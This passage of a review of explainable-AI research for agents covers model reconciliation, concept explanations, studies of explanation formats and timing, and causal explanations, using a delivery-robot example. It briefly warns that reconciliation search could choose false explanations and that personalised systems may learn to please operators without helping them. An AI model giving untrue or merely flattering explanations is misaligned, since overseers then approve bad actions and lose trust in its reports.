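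1. Each observer labels steps of the robot's behaviour as explicable or not, given various sets of messages. The questions are hypothetical: if you had received these messages, would this step make sense to you?
2. The system trains a labelling function for each observer and uses it to find the smallest set of messages that would make every step in that observer's data explicable.
3. It writes this set as a row of ones and zeros, one digit per message, and groups observers with similar rows. With the water message first and the open-route message second, the robot's supervisors would be 10, 01 and 11.
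4. It repeats the grouping with one group, two groups and so on, up to one group per observer. Each time, it counts the disagreements, which are pairs of opposite labels that members of the same group gave to the same step with the same messages.
5. The count falls steeply while new groups separate people with different beliefs, and then levels off. The system takes the number of groups at this bend as the number of types.
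6. It pools the data in each group and trains one labelling function per type.

When a new supervisor arrives, the system must choose messages without knowing her type. Soni and colleagues define the cost of explaining a run of m steps to a user of type t as

C = Σᵢ [ λ · Cₑ(Eᵢ) + Σⱼ (1 − Lₜ(τⱼ, E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eᵢ)) · C_inexp ]

where i runs from 1 to m and j from 1 to i. The first term is the cost of communication. Eᵢ is the set of messages sent at step i, Cₑ is the cost of sending them, and λ sets how much this counts. The second term is the cost of confusion. Lₜ is 1 if the user would find step τⱼ explicable after all the messages so far, and 0 if not, so every inexplicable step adds C_inexp.

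The inner sum covers all the steps shown so far, so a confusing step adds to the cost again at each later step until a message resolves it. Suppose the robot's trip has three steps, only the initial turn puzzles the supervisor who thinks water is harmless, and every cost and λ equal 1. If the robot sends the message about water immediately, the total is 1. If it waits until the third step, the total is 3, with two for the confusion and one for the message. The total is also 3 if it says nothing. With λ at 4, an immediate message would raise the total to 4, so saying nothing would be better.

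The supervisor's type is hidden, so Soni and colleagues treat the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent must act without seeing part of the state. The system can add a message or show the next step. It observes the labels the supervisor gives and raises the probability of each type that was likely to give them. Suppose the system starts by considering it equally likely that the supervisor thinks water is harmless or thinks the long route is blocked. It sends the message about water, but the supervisor still marks the turn as unexpected. If supervisors who think the long route is blocked do this 95 per cent of the time, and those who think water is harmless do it 5 per cent of the time, the probability that this supervisor thinks the route is blocked rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The system should then send the message that the long route is open.

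Solving such problems exactly is impractical for long interactions. The fastest approximation that worked well, QMDP, plans as though the user's type will become clear after the next step. It therefore never withholds a message just to learn from the user's reaction, but the user's reactions still reveal a lot about their type.

### How well the inference worked

Soni and colleagues tested the system on simulated users in two small worlds, a grid of four rooms and a disaster area where a robot rescues a victim. The clustering found the correct types in every case but one, where it merged two types that needed no explanations. They then compared QMDP with an ideal system that knew the user's type, and with a baseline that trained one labelling function on everybody's data. With λ at 1, the ideal system's average cost in the disaster area was 1.73. QMDP added 0.93 to this and the baseline added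 12.06. In the four rooms, the ideal cost was 0.55, and the additions were 0.62 and 7.40. Recognising types was clearly better than treating everyone alike. However, QMDP's average cost in the four rooms was more than twice the ideal, although the researchers describe their system as quite close to it.

In their user study, 40 people judged the rescue robot's behaviour. The researchers assigned each person one of five types by giving them a task description containing that type's mistakes. One type, for example, believed that refuelling was unnecessary and that puddles could break the robot. Half the participants received personalised explanations, and the other half explanations meant to make the behaviour explicable to all five types.

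| Average result | Personalised | For all types | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (seconds) | 100.85 | 120.48 | .04 |
| Steps still inexplicable at the end | 0.65 | 1.45 | .032 |
| Quiz score out of 4 | 3.45 | 2.6 | .024 |

The group that received explanations for all types was more confused, even though its messages were supposed to cover every type's mistakes. This fits the researchers' concern that unnecessary messages overwhelm people.

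The study is weaker evidence about real users. The participants had learned their mistaken beliefs minutes earlier, and the researchers told them to update their knowledge whenever the robot explained something. The labelling functions came from simulated observers, whom the researchers had already sorted perfectly into types. The experiment therefore tested whether the system could recognise one of five known types during a conversation, not whether clustering can find types among people who arrive with their own beliefs.

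The way the system updates its probabilities is also a problem. At every step, it multiplies in the likelihood of the labels for all the steps so far. In the user study, the interface kept a person's earlier labels unless the person changed them, so a single careless click could repeatedly count as new evidence and make the system too confident about the wrong type.

### Finding words for what the agent detects

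The messages in these studies use words that the researchers wrote, such as "fragile" or "puddle". A robot that learned from camera images may have nothing in its network that corresponds to "wet paving". Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, call this a vocabulary mismatch. To address it, they train a classifier for each concept the user cares about, using positive and negative examples, to detect whether the concept applies in a given state. The user then proposes an alternative to the agent's plan, and the system uses those concepts to explain why the alternative would fail or have a higher total cost than the agent's plan.

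Suppose a supervisor asks why the robot doesn't cut through the library. The side door is shut, so that plan would fail. The system lists the concepts that are absent at the point of failure, say "door open", "daylight" and "full battery". It then samples nearby states from a simulator and looks for those where the robot gets through. If the robot succeeds once in the dark, the system rules out "daylight" as a precondition, and one success with a half-empty battery rules out "full battery". "Door open" is true in every successful case, so the system gives it as the missing precondition. If no concept remains, the system reports that the user's vocabulary is too small to explain the failure.

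When an alternative would work but cost more, the system finds the lowest cost of an action among sampled states where a concept applies. In the robot's example, the long route costs 4.5 in time and damage. If crossing wet paving never costs less than 5 in the samples, the system can tell the supervisor that crossing wet paving costs at least 5. This is enough to explain why the short route is worse, because that one step costs more than the whole long route.

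Classifiers make mistakes, so the system attaches a probability to each explanation. The probability also shows when the evidence is weak. If the library door is nearly always open, for example, it will be open in most successful samples whether or not it matters. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, one correct explanation reached a probability of only 0.511 because its concept was so common, even though the search had eliminated every competing concept.

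The researchers also used two versions of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and collected concepts from people who had played them. Six people supplied 25 concepts for one version, and seven supplied 38 for the other. The search found the correct precondition or cost in every test. When 20 people compared an explanation that named a missing precondition with a shorter one that only identified the failing action, 19 preferred the longer one. For costs, 16 of 20 preferred the explanation with concepts to a plain list of what each step would cost.

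In another experiment, participants played a Sokoban game in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push the box. Those who received concept explanations after an illegal move finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those who received saliency maps. But the comparison was uneven, because the concept explanation gave players the key to the puzzle by naming the condition they had failed to meet, while the map only highlighted a region containing the switch. The result supports using words to teach the rules of a task. It doesn't show that people understood an agent better, since they were solving the puzzle themselves.

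### What the methods take for granted

The types in Soni and colleagues' system are fixed once learned, which they name as a limitation. If a supervisor thinks the robot goes the long way to avoid a rival courier firm, and none of the observers had that idea, the system will assign her to whichever type gives the most similar labels. It might then send her messages about water indefinitely. Her beliefs may also change between visits for reasons unrelated to its explanations.

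Observers also have to label honestly and carefully. They answer many hypothetical questions about how they would react to a message they haven't received, and people aren't always good at predicting that. Some may mark everything as explicable to finish sooner. The seven people whom Sreedharan and colleagues excluded from the warehouse study might have done this, or they might have found nothing odd. Excluding them made the data cleaner, but a deployed system would have to deal with such people.

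The user also has to believe the messages. A supervisor who has seen the robot drive through puddles without harm has reason to doubt that water damages it, and the labelling functions don't account for how much she trusts the robot. Even if she believes the message, she may not draw the right conclusion. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the user can plan as well as the agent, so that the best plan will be obvious to both once their models agree. But someone who knows every cost on the campus may still not see that a long detour has a lower total cost.

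A more serious assumption is that the agent is right. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) lists it among the standard conditions of the problem. If the robot's map is out of date, model reconciliation would try to correct the supervisor's accurate belief that the short route is dry. The method could also be used to give false explanations. Chakraborti and colleagues allow only changes that match the agent's model, but they point out that without this rule the same search could choose messages that the agent's model contradicts. Sreedharan and colleagues note that their learned version doesn't require the messages to be true.

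Some recent work lets corrections go both ways. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neither the person nor the robot is likely to have a complete model, and uses a language model to process a dialogue in which either can raise a discrepancy. A related proposal in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) covers cases where both models are incomplete but contain nothing false. That would help a robot whose model is missing the roadworks, but the outdated map contains a false entry, which is a harder case.

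### From planning agents to learned ones

Most of these methods were built for agents that plan with an explicit model of the task. Baier and colleagues consider model reconciliation relevant to reinforcement learning but find that very little work has applied it there. Soni and colleagues use the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning, but their robots follow the optimal policy for a model that the researchers wrote. The concept method in *Bridging the Gap* needs only a simulator to sample from, so it could in principle explain a learned agent, but in the published tests the researchers produced the plans by playing the games.

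If the robot has only a Q-value of 1.0 for the short route and no explicit model of what water does, a system can't compare the supervisor's belief about water with the robot's. The designers could supply the missing facts from the simulator or the reward function, but the trained network may not have learned those facts correctly.

The other difficulty is that learned behaviour may not be optimal. Model reconciliation looks for true corrections to the user's model of the task that make the agent's action look optimal. No such corrections exist when the robot takes the long route on a dry day because the paving is dark. A supervisor with a perfect model of the task would rightly find the detour inexplicable, and would need to be told about the fault in the policy. A developer could still take the failed search as a sign that the agent, rather than the user, needs correcting.

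Two papers from 2026 partly extend this approach to newer systems. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, give a reinforcement learning agent an estimate of its observer's model, with the same structure as its own but different probabilities. They propose that the agent explain an action with a saliency map that helps the observer infer which policy it is following. They report no numerical tests of these explanations, and they acknowledge that such maps may not suit people who don't know how the system works. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses a large language model to read the user's question and the robot's records and predict where the user's and robot's models differ. This removes one of the least realistic assumptions in the earlier work, that the user's model is written out. But the language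 model still relies on the robot's explicit object database and world model, which a trained policy network does not provide.

There is some evidence that people think about learned agents in terms of a task model. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) analysed 363 written explanations by people who were learning to predict a robot's policy. The most common kind mentioned features of the environment, their costs and the trade-offs between them, which suggests that people were trying to infer the robot's rewards. A message about the cost of water would fit easily into this reasoning.

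People also have mistaken beliefs about learning itself, which a model of the task leaves out. *Grounding Insight* (2026) draws on 816 statements by people who had observed learning agents. Many took exploration for randomness or concluded that the agent wasn't learning, because they judged learning by visible success. A supervisor who knows the exact penalty for water may still think the robot is broken when it tries the wet route during training to find out what happens. She needs an explanation of how the robot learns, which none of the messages about water or roadworks would give her.

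## Expertise, preference and measured benefit to the user

A message that corrects someone's beliefs about the robot can take several forms. For example, if an operator in the campus control room approves or overrides each route the delivery robot proposes, the system could explain a proposal with a sentence, a saliency map of the junction, or a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to a route).

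There are three reasons to choose one of these formats for the operator: she can follow it, she likes it, or she makes better decisions with it. They don't always favour the same format. She may be able to follow all three formats and like the sentence best because it takes two seconds to read. But on a dry day, the sentence "the long route is safer" would sound reasonable to her, and she would approve a pointless detour. The tree would show that the choice of route depends on whether the paving is dark, so she could spot the mistake.

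### The format people rate highest

*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) compared four ways of presenting the policy of a simulated car on a highway. The policy was a decision tree with three levels of questions, which the researchers took from a collection of policies specified by people. Each of the 231 online participants saw it in one format: the tree itself, a paragraph generated from the tree, a simplified and indented version of that paragraph, or a short program. All four formats contained the same rules that controlled the car, so none was more accurate than another.

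Participants predicted the car's next moves in four short clips, first without the explanation and then with it, and rated their confidence each time. A correct prediction earned points equal to the confidence rating, from 0.2 to 1, and a wrong one lost the same amount. The main score was the total with the explanation minus the total without it. For example, someone who was wrong with a confidence of 0.6 and then right with a confidence of 0.8 gained 1.4 points on that clip.

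People who saw the tree correctly predicted an estimated 1.3 more of the four clips than those who saw the simplified text, and 1.1 more than those who saw the generated paragraph. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree (p < .05) or the program (p < .001). A developer who chose a format by these ratings would have left people less able to predict what the car would do.

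Compared with the tree or the program, the simplified text helped people with little computing experience more than it helped experienced people. Experienced people also gave text a smaller lead over the program when rating usefulness. The best format on average may therefore not be the best for a novice. However, only 46 participants reported any computing experience, and they rated it themselves. Whether people described themselves as visual or verbal learners made no significant difference.

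The researchers also varied people's first impression of the car. Before making predictions, some participants watched the car reach a finish line and others watched it crash, although the same policy produced both videos. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude toward the agent, but they found the explanation no less useful or easy to use, and their prediction scores were no lower. If the operator first saw the robot slide into a flower bed, her dislike of it would be poor evidence that its explanations weren't helping her.

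### Accepting wrong advice

The operator also must decide whether to follow the robot's advice. Accepting wrong advice is called inappropriate compliance, and explanations can encourage it by making bad advice sound well founded. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) measured inappropriate compliance in a driving simulator.

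Participants directed a self-driving car through a city laid out as a seven-by-seven grid by choosing the turn at each junction. A small map showed the car and the goal but not the roadblocks, so participants depended on a digital adviser that suggested a turn and explained it. The explanation was a sentence, a decision tree or a feature map, which is a kind of saliency map.

About 30 per cent of the time, the adviser suggested the opposite of the best direction. When it did, its explanation mentioned something irrelevant, such as the weather or the radio. The researchers told participants about this rule beforehand, so anyone who read an explanation carefully could recognise bad advice and do the reverse.

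The adviser was a breadth-first search algorithm, not a learned agent. To find the best direction, it explored routes outward from the car until one reached the goal. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand. The experiment therefore shows how people use each format when the explanation contains a reliable clue to a mistake. A learned agent's explanation may contain no such clue. For example, the explanation for the robot that avoids dark paving could be a fluent sentence about safety.

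In the first study, 30 people completed three tasks with each format. They ranked sentences above feature maps and feature maps above trees (p < .001 for each comparison). They also accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with feature maps (p = .002). Trees took the longest to read, but a smaller share of the mistakes people made with them were consecutive. Silva and colleagues think trees make it easier for people to see what they have just misread. They found no significant differences in performance when they grouped participants by favourite format, so there was no sign that people did better with the format they preferred.

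Participants sometimes took wrong turns by following an explanation they had recognised as faulty, because it pointed towards the goal and they hoped it would be right this time. A different format would probably not have stopped them.

The averages also hide differences between people. *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023) reports early results from 17 participants in this experiment. Over a quarter did best with a format other than sentences, and 20 per cent preferred trees to feature maps, the reverse of the group's ranking. Several did worst with the format they liked most. If these differences are stable, giving everyone sentences, or giving each person their favourite format, would leave some people with an explanation that doesn't work for them.

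### Balancing preference against mistakes

Silva and colleagues built a system that learns both what a person likes and what helps them. It chooses a format at each junction as follows:

1. After every turn, the system asks whether the person would like more explanations in the format they just saw. It also records whether they took the best direction.
2. It calculates a penalty for each format from the person's feedback. If N is the number of times the format has appeared, with p positive and n negative responses, the penalty is n × (N/p), divided by the number of formats with at least one negative response.
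3. It turns the penalties into probabilities that add up to 1, using the exponential formula described earlier for SARFA with a minus sign, so that a higher penalty gives a lower probability. The result is the preference distribution, d_P.
4. It repeats the calculation with correct and wrong turns in place of positive and negative feedback. This gives the performance distribution, d_T.
5. A neural network predicts which direction the person is about to choose. If that is the best direction, the weight λ is the probability the network gives it. If not, λ is 1 minus that probability.
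6. The system draws the next format at random from the mixture d_B = λd_P + (1 − λ)d_T.

The system thus follows people's preferences when they are likely to be right anyway, and favours whatever has helped them when a mistake is likely. Suppose the campus operator has seen ten sentences and ten trees, with these invented results:

| | Sentences | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted more / did not | 9 / 1 | 5 / 5 |
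| Probability based on feedback | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Right / wrong decisions | 6 / 4 | 9 / 1 |
| Probability based on decisions | 0.06 | 0.94 |

If the network gives her a 0.8 probability of choosing the right route, λ is 0.8 and she has an 80 per cent chance of getting a sentence. If it gives her a 0.7 probability of choosing wrongly, λ is 0.3 and the chance drops to 34 per cent.

The probabilities in the table are extreme for so little data because the formula uses counts, not rates. Suppose instead that she had made 5 mistakes in 25 decisions with sentences and 1 in 3 with trees. Her error rate would be higher with trees, but the penalty for trees would be much smaller, and the performance distribution would give trees a probability of 0.91. Using counts is useful because it brings back formats that the system has hardly tried, but it also means that a high probability may be based on almost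 no evidence.

### Did the balancing help?

The second study had 60 participants. Each completed three tasks with the balanced system and three with one of four alternatives. Three of these chose formats by preference alone, by performance alone or at random, and the fourth always used sentences.

| Alternative | People | Wrong advice accepted | Fit with preferences, judged afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
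| Preference alone | 12 | Less with balancing (p = .018) | No significant difference (p = .117) |
| Random format | 12 | Less with balancing (p = .033) | Better with balancing (p = .036) |
| Performance alone | 24 | No significant difference (p = .146) | No significant difference (p = .959) |
| Always sentences | 12 | No significant difference (p = .869) | No significant difference (p = .825) |

The comparison with the preference-only system shows the conflict most directly. People gave that system more positive feedback during use (p = .020), but they accepted more wrong advice and took more unnecessary steps (p = .038). The performance-only system did not use their feedback, but they did not rate it significantly worse at meeting their preferences. Silva and colleagues suggest that people felt accommodated as long as they were getting to the goal.

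These results are weaker than they look. The researchers compared the balanced system with four alternatives on five measures, which makes 20 tests. A standard correction would require a p-value below .0025, and none of the results comes close. The researchers estimate that they would have needed over 240 participants for the whole study.

The last row of the table matters most for anyone deciding whether to build such a system, because balancing was no better than giving everyone sentences. Silva and colleagues see this result as favorable because they expect the balanced system to do no worse than the best format in a new setting, and to avoid the need for a preliminary study to identify that format. But 12 people are far too few to show that two systems are equally good. The balanced system also needed preliminary research, since the researchers trained its prediction network on data from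 the first study and its pilots.

The system also needs the best direction at every junction, both to count mistakes and to set λ. The researchers acknowledge that this information may be hard to obtain outside a simulator. If the campus system could determine that the short route was better, it could propose that route itself. Without that information, it could count the operator's mistakes after deliveries arrived late, but it could not predict them.

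### Explaining while the work goes on

Silva and colleagues stopped the clock while participants read. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested how explanations affect a teammate who is busy with a job and doesn't get that pause. Their participants worked in the video game Minecraft with an assistant that gathered materials and made tools. The researchers designed the assistant's policy by hand as a set of small decision trees, intended to stand in for readable policies that an agent might learn.

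In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about it every two minutes. They saw the assistant with no explanation, with a status phrase such as "Craft Axe", or with the decision tree it was using. Status phrases and trees both helped people understand how the assistant made decisions, but only trees significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next.

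On this evidence, the tree seems the best choice. In the second experiment, 30 people built a house with the assistant as fast as they could, once with each kind of display. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, but their speeds when building alone fell into two clusters. The researchers called the 13 slower builders novices and the 17 faster ones experts.

Novices finished sooner with status phrases than with trees or no explanation (p < .05 for both), and trees didn't help them more than having no explanation. Experts took longer with explanations than without them (p < .05). They were also slower when the display included the assistant's guesses about what they were doing than when it showed only the assistant's own policy. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already knew roughly what to expect from the assistant, so reading the explanations took more time than it saved.

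Both novices and experts still rated the assistant with the tree as a better teammate and more intelligent than the one with no explanation. The tree did best on understanding and ratings but made neither group faster, so people can follow and like an explanation that doesn't help them do the task. The researchers divided participants into novices and experts only after seeing the build times, and both groups were small, so the exact pattern needs replication.

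"Expertise" also means different things in these studies. Paleja's experts were good at the task, while Tambwekar and Gombolay's experienced participants knew about computers. A new operator with a programming degree might badly need a decision tree and read it easily, while a porter who has worked on the campus for 20 years might find the tree baffling and have no use for it. Asking both of them to rate their expertise from 1 to 5 would therefore help very little in choosing which explanation to give.

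### Choosing when to speak

If reading an explanation distracts the user from the work, a system can explain less or only at certain times. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tried this with a learned agent in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*. A person and the agent cooked and served soup together in Overcooked-AI, a game many researchers use to test cooperation. One part of the agent, the manager, picks a subtask such as fetching an onion, and another part carries it out. The explanations described the manager's choice in words.

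The manager makes a new choice at every step of the game. In pilot tests with eight students, announcing all of them was overwhelming, and many of the messages reported brief fluctuations that didn't matter to the other player. The final system therefore speaks only in four situations:

- The person is standing where the agent wants to go, or close to its path.
- The agent has chosen a subtask that is essential for progress, such as adding the last onion to a soup.
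- The agent has moved a set distance since its last message.
- The agent has switched to a new subtask.

The system ranks these situations by priority and leaves at least six seconds between messages. The 38 participants played four 80-second sessions. Fourteen received no explanations, 14 read them at the bottom of the screen, and 10 heard them.

The mean score was 125.0 without explanations and 114.2 with them (p = .136). This doesn't establish whether the explanations did harm, because the difference was about half a standard deviation and the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.86 standard deviations. Nearly all the participants were keen gamers, so the results can't show what novices would gain.

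Scores rose by 9.3 points per session with explanations and by 4.6 without them (p = .087), and the researchers suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent. But the averages and slopes imply that the groups with explanations rose from about 100 points to about 128, while the group without them rose from about 118 to about 132, so people with explanations were apparently catching up after a worse start. The estimate is also unstable. In the extended abstract that Fernandes and Sardinha published earlier in 2026, the group without explanations improved by 5.4 points per session, and the comparison was further from significance (p = .158).

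Choosing when to give an explanation did not guarantee that people noticed it. Several participants in the text group overlooked the explanations until the later sessions. Nobody seems to have missed the spoken ones, but people who heard them rated their bond with the agent lower, at 3.2 on a seven-point scale, against 4.3 with text and 4.7 without explanations (p = .003 across the groups). Fernandes and Sardinha think a voice leads people to expect a partner that does what it says. The manager can switch subtasks at the next step, however, and one participant in the text group complained that the agent kept announcing one thing and doing another. The lower bond rating comes from only ten listeners, and the extended abstract had reported no significant effects on such measures.

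The problem of abandoned intentions would also affect the delivery robot. If it announces "I'm stopping at the door" because stopping is its preferred action at that instant, the message is accurate when the courier hears it but may be false a second later. The designers would have to make the robot keep to what it has announced, at least long enough for the courier to act on it, because a better rule for when to speak would not solve the problem.

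### When personalising is worthwhile

A good default is enough when one format works for most people and a poor match does little harm. In the driving simulator, sentences worked for most people, and the balanced system did not improve on them. Finding a good default takes one study with a few dozen people, whereas a personalised system has to learn about each user separately.

The most important evidence is how often a user accepts wrong advice, and one user provides very little of it. If 30 per cent of the robot's proposals are wrong, an operator who uses a format ten times will see only about three wrong proposals. If the operator accepts one of them with sentences and two with trees, the difference could easily be due to chance. The early driving results, with 17 participants, had the same problem on a slightly larger scale, so some of the differences between participants may also have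 been due to chance.

A system could try to save time by tailoring explanations to what it already knows about a person, such as age, personality or previous experience. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) questions this approach and suggests that researchers may use such characteristics partly because they are easy to collect. According to Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, few of the characteristics that the study examined were linked to how well people understood the system. Writing explanations for different groups is also difficult. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), language models adapted explanations of task plans to readers such as AI experts and non-experts. Participants correctly identified the intended reader 49.8 per cent of the time for a construction task and 62.4 per cent for an agricultural one, and had particular trouble recognising the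 explanations for non-experts. The test didn't measure whether the explanations helped readers.

The strongest evidence in favour of personalising comes from outside the study of agents. Munduku and Negre explained recommendations to 122 people in six sentences, varying only the order of the sentences. They put first the kinds of information that had been most prominent in four earlier texts in which the person interpreted similar information. Participants answered 86.5 per cent of comprehension questions correctly with an order based on their own texts, 66.0 per cent with one based on somebody else's texts, and 63.9 per cent with one based on the other participants as a group. This shows that four responses can be enough to personalise an explanation if they are rich. But the order had no reliable effect on whether people accepted the recommendation, and no participant had to follow an agent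 whose behaviour unfolds over time.

A personalised system may also learn to please the operator without helping her. Her preferences are easy to collect, since she can click "more like this" after every route. Evidence of benefit accumulates slowly, because she approves a bad route only occasionally and nobody may notice until the parcel is late. A system that learns from both will therefore learn which explanations she likes long before it learns which ones help her. In Tintarev and Masthoff's earlier study of recommendations, which Munduku and Negre cite, personalised explanations made people more satisfied but their decisions less effective.

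It would be safer to start the campus operator with the format that led to the fewest wrong approvals in a trial with people doing her job. If her answers to a few test questions show that she can't follow it, the system should replace it. Her preference can then decide between formats that do about equally well, and she should be able to turn explanations off once she knows the robot. She would still need some way to learn that the robot's behaviour had changed, because without explanations she relies on a mental model that an update could make wrong.

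## What a causal explanation of an agent's action requires

In any of these formats, the operator may learn that the delivery robot took the long route because the short one was wet. This could mean that the wet paving made the robot change routes, which is a claim about its policy. It could also mean that changing routes prevented a fall, which is a claim about the campus. A system can have good evidence for either claim without having any for the other.

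### Variables, equations and interventions

Researchers can separate such claims with a structural causal model. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of how people explain things to each other, recommends the version by Halpern and Pearl to AI researchers. Its exogenous variables, or noise terms, get their values from outside the model. Every other variable has an equation that gives its value from the rest. A model of the robot's junction might have two exogenous variables, the rain and the type of stone, and four invented equations:

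- Wet = 1 if it has rained, otherwise 0.
- Dark = 1 if Wet = 1 or the stone is dark, otherwise 0.
- Route = long if Dark = 1, otherwise short.
- Expected slips = 0.5 if Route = short and Wet = 1, otherwise 0.05.

An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose it rains on 3 days in 10 and the stone is pale, so every dark path the robot meets is wet. If somebody paints the path, which sets Dark to 1, the path is dark every day but still wet on only 3 days in 10. Seeing a dark path is therefore good evidence of water, even though darkening the path does not make it wet.

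People often confuse three kinds of claim that need different evidence:

| Claim | For the robot | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A feature correlates with the action | It usually goes round when the path is wet | Records of its trips |
| A feature causes the action | Changing the path would change the route | A change to that feature alone |
| The action causes an outcome | Going round prevents slips | Trips by both routes in the same conditions |

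The third equation describes the policy, and the developer doesn't know it in advance. She may suspect that Route depends on Wet instead of Dark. On pale stone, ordinary weather can't settle the matter, but two interventions can:

| Path | Policy that responds to water | Policy that responds to darkness |
|---|---|---|
| Dry and pale | Short | Short |
| Wet and dark | Long | Long |
| Dry but painted dark | Short | Long |
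| Wet but kept pale | Long | Short |

Rain causes the detour under both policies. If the robot responds to darkness, rain causes the detour only by darkening the stone, and it would have no effect if the path stayed pale. The explanation "It went round because the path was wet" would then be true, but the operator would still be surprised when the robot detoured around dry, dark paving.

### Tracing an action to its reward

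*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) adds actions to the structural causal model. In the graph of the resulting action influence model, each arrow between two state variables is labelled with an action. A variable has a separate equation for every action that affects it, and the chains of arrows end in rewards.

A small graph for the robot could have two chains, Wetness → Slips → Damage and Distance → Minutes → Time. Wetness runs from 0 to 1, and the door is 200 metres away. The invented equations depend on the route:

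| Variable | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Expected slips | 0.05 + 0.45 × wetness | 0.05 |
| Minutes | 0.02 × distance | 0.04 × distance |

Each slip reduces the reward by 10 and each minute reduces it by 0.5. On a fully wet day, the equations therefore give the same amounts for damage and time as the earlier reward decomposition, but the chains also identify what happens on the path to produce those amounts.

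To answer "Why this action?", the system follows the arrows from the variable that the action changes to the rewards. It reports only the first variable in the chain, the last one before the reward, and the reward itself. To answer "Why not the other action?", it computes what would follow from the alternative in the current state and reports where the two chains differ. Here the robot expects 0.05 slips instead of 0.5, and its goal is to avoid damage. The answer would also include the extra four minutes, because the definition keeps every difference, even one that favours the alternative.

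Madumal and colleagues asked why an agent playing the video game StarCraft II built a supply depot and not a barracks. The agent had one depot, compared with three in the simulated case where a barracks would have been the better choice. The explanation was that the agent built the depot to increase its number of depots, because its goal was to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

The researchers draw the arrows by hand and estimate the equations from the agent's experience. After each step, they update only the equations for the action the agent took. They tested the equations by predicting the agent's next action, choosing the action whose equation shows the largest gap between a variable's current and predicted values. This rule doesn't use the agent's policy, but it assumes that the agent behaves well. With equations fitted by linear regression, the predictions were right 94.7 per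 cent of the time in StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables, but only 56.9 per cent of the time for a walking robot with continuous actions, which the method can't handle accurately.

### The StarCraft II study

Madumal and colleagues then recruited 120 people online and divided them evenly among four groups. One group saw causal explanations, and another saw a version with more detailed actions in the graph. A third group saw explanations that only named a variable the action was likely to increase, and the fourth saw no explanations.

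Participants watched five short clips and could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. They then predicted its next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction earned nothing.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, more detailed | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

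The causal group did significantly better than the group with no explanation (p = .006) and the relevant-variable group (p = .034). The group given the more detailed version did not do significantly better than either. Scoring "I don't know" as zero hardly changed the averages, which means the causal group predicted about 5.5 of the eight actions correctly and the group with no explanation about 4.2.

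Participants also rated the causal explanations as more complete, more sufficient in detail and more satisfying than the relevant-variable ones, but not significantly easier to understand (p = .316). The explanations made no significant difference to any of the four trust ratings. Madumal and colleagues remark that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

This is good evidence that a chain from action to goal helps people predict an agent, but weaker evidence that the chain describes the agent's policy. Someone who learns that depots support an army, and that an army destroys buildings, has learned about the game and could use that knowledge to predict what many competent players would do.

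### Someone has to draw the graph

Madumal and colleagues say that needing a ready-made graph is a weakness, though they argue that people can specify the direction of effects fairly easily and test their assumptions against data. The greater risk is that the graph leaves out a variable. The robot's graph has none for the colour of the paving, so colour can't appear in any explanation, however well the equations fit.

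Later methods learn the arrows from data. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) needs no expert graph and can handle continuous actions. According to Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, it finds the arrows with conditional independence tests, which check whether two variables remain related once others are taken into account. These tests become very slow as the number of variables grows. Zhang and colleagues use a faster procedure:

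1. They record a trained agent's play and describe each step with variables chosen by experts. In MicroRTS, a small strategy game, these are the numbers of each type of unit on each side.
2. For every pair of variables, they train a model to predict the next change in one from the current value of the other, with all the remaining variables as controls.
3. They use the model to estimate, for each recorded situation, how that change would differ if the second variable were higher.
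4. They draw an arrow if at least 97.5 per cent of these estimates have the same sign.

With 14 variables, this took 0.5 seconds, compared with 7.4 and 20.9 seconds for two methods based on independence tests. The resulting models correctly predicted 86.0 per cent of the agent's actions in a simplified MicroRTS, compared with 80.3 per cent for a decision tree. The tree did better in the simplest environment, balancing a pole on a cart (94.1 per cent against 91.4).

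With this procedure, experts no longer have to draw the arrows by hand, but they still choose the variables. The procedure also assumes that their list includes everything that influences both ends of an arrow. In MicroRTS, unit counts omit the units' positions, which could affect both what a player builds next and what it loses. An arrow's meaning can also be unclear. An arrow from barracks to light units might reflect the game's rules, which let barracks produce light units, or the agent's preference for producing them.

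### Effects that the agent never tried

Suppose the robot stopped taking the short route in the wet after training. Its records since then show short trips on dry days and long trips on wet ones. Because wetness was 0 on every short trip, the equation 0.05 + 0.45 × wetness fits these records, but so do 0.05 + 2 × wetness and a constant 0.05, in which water has no effect. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that several decision models can fit the same observations but differ in what they imply an agent should do.

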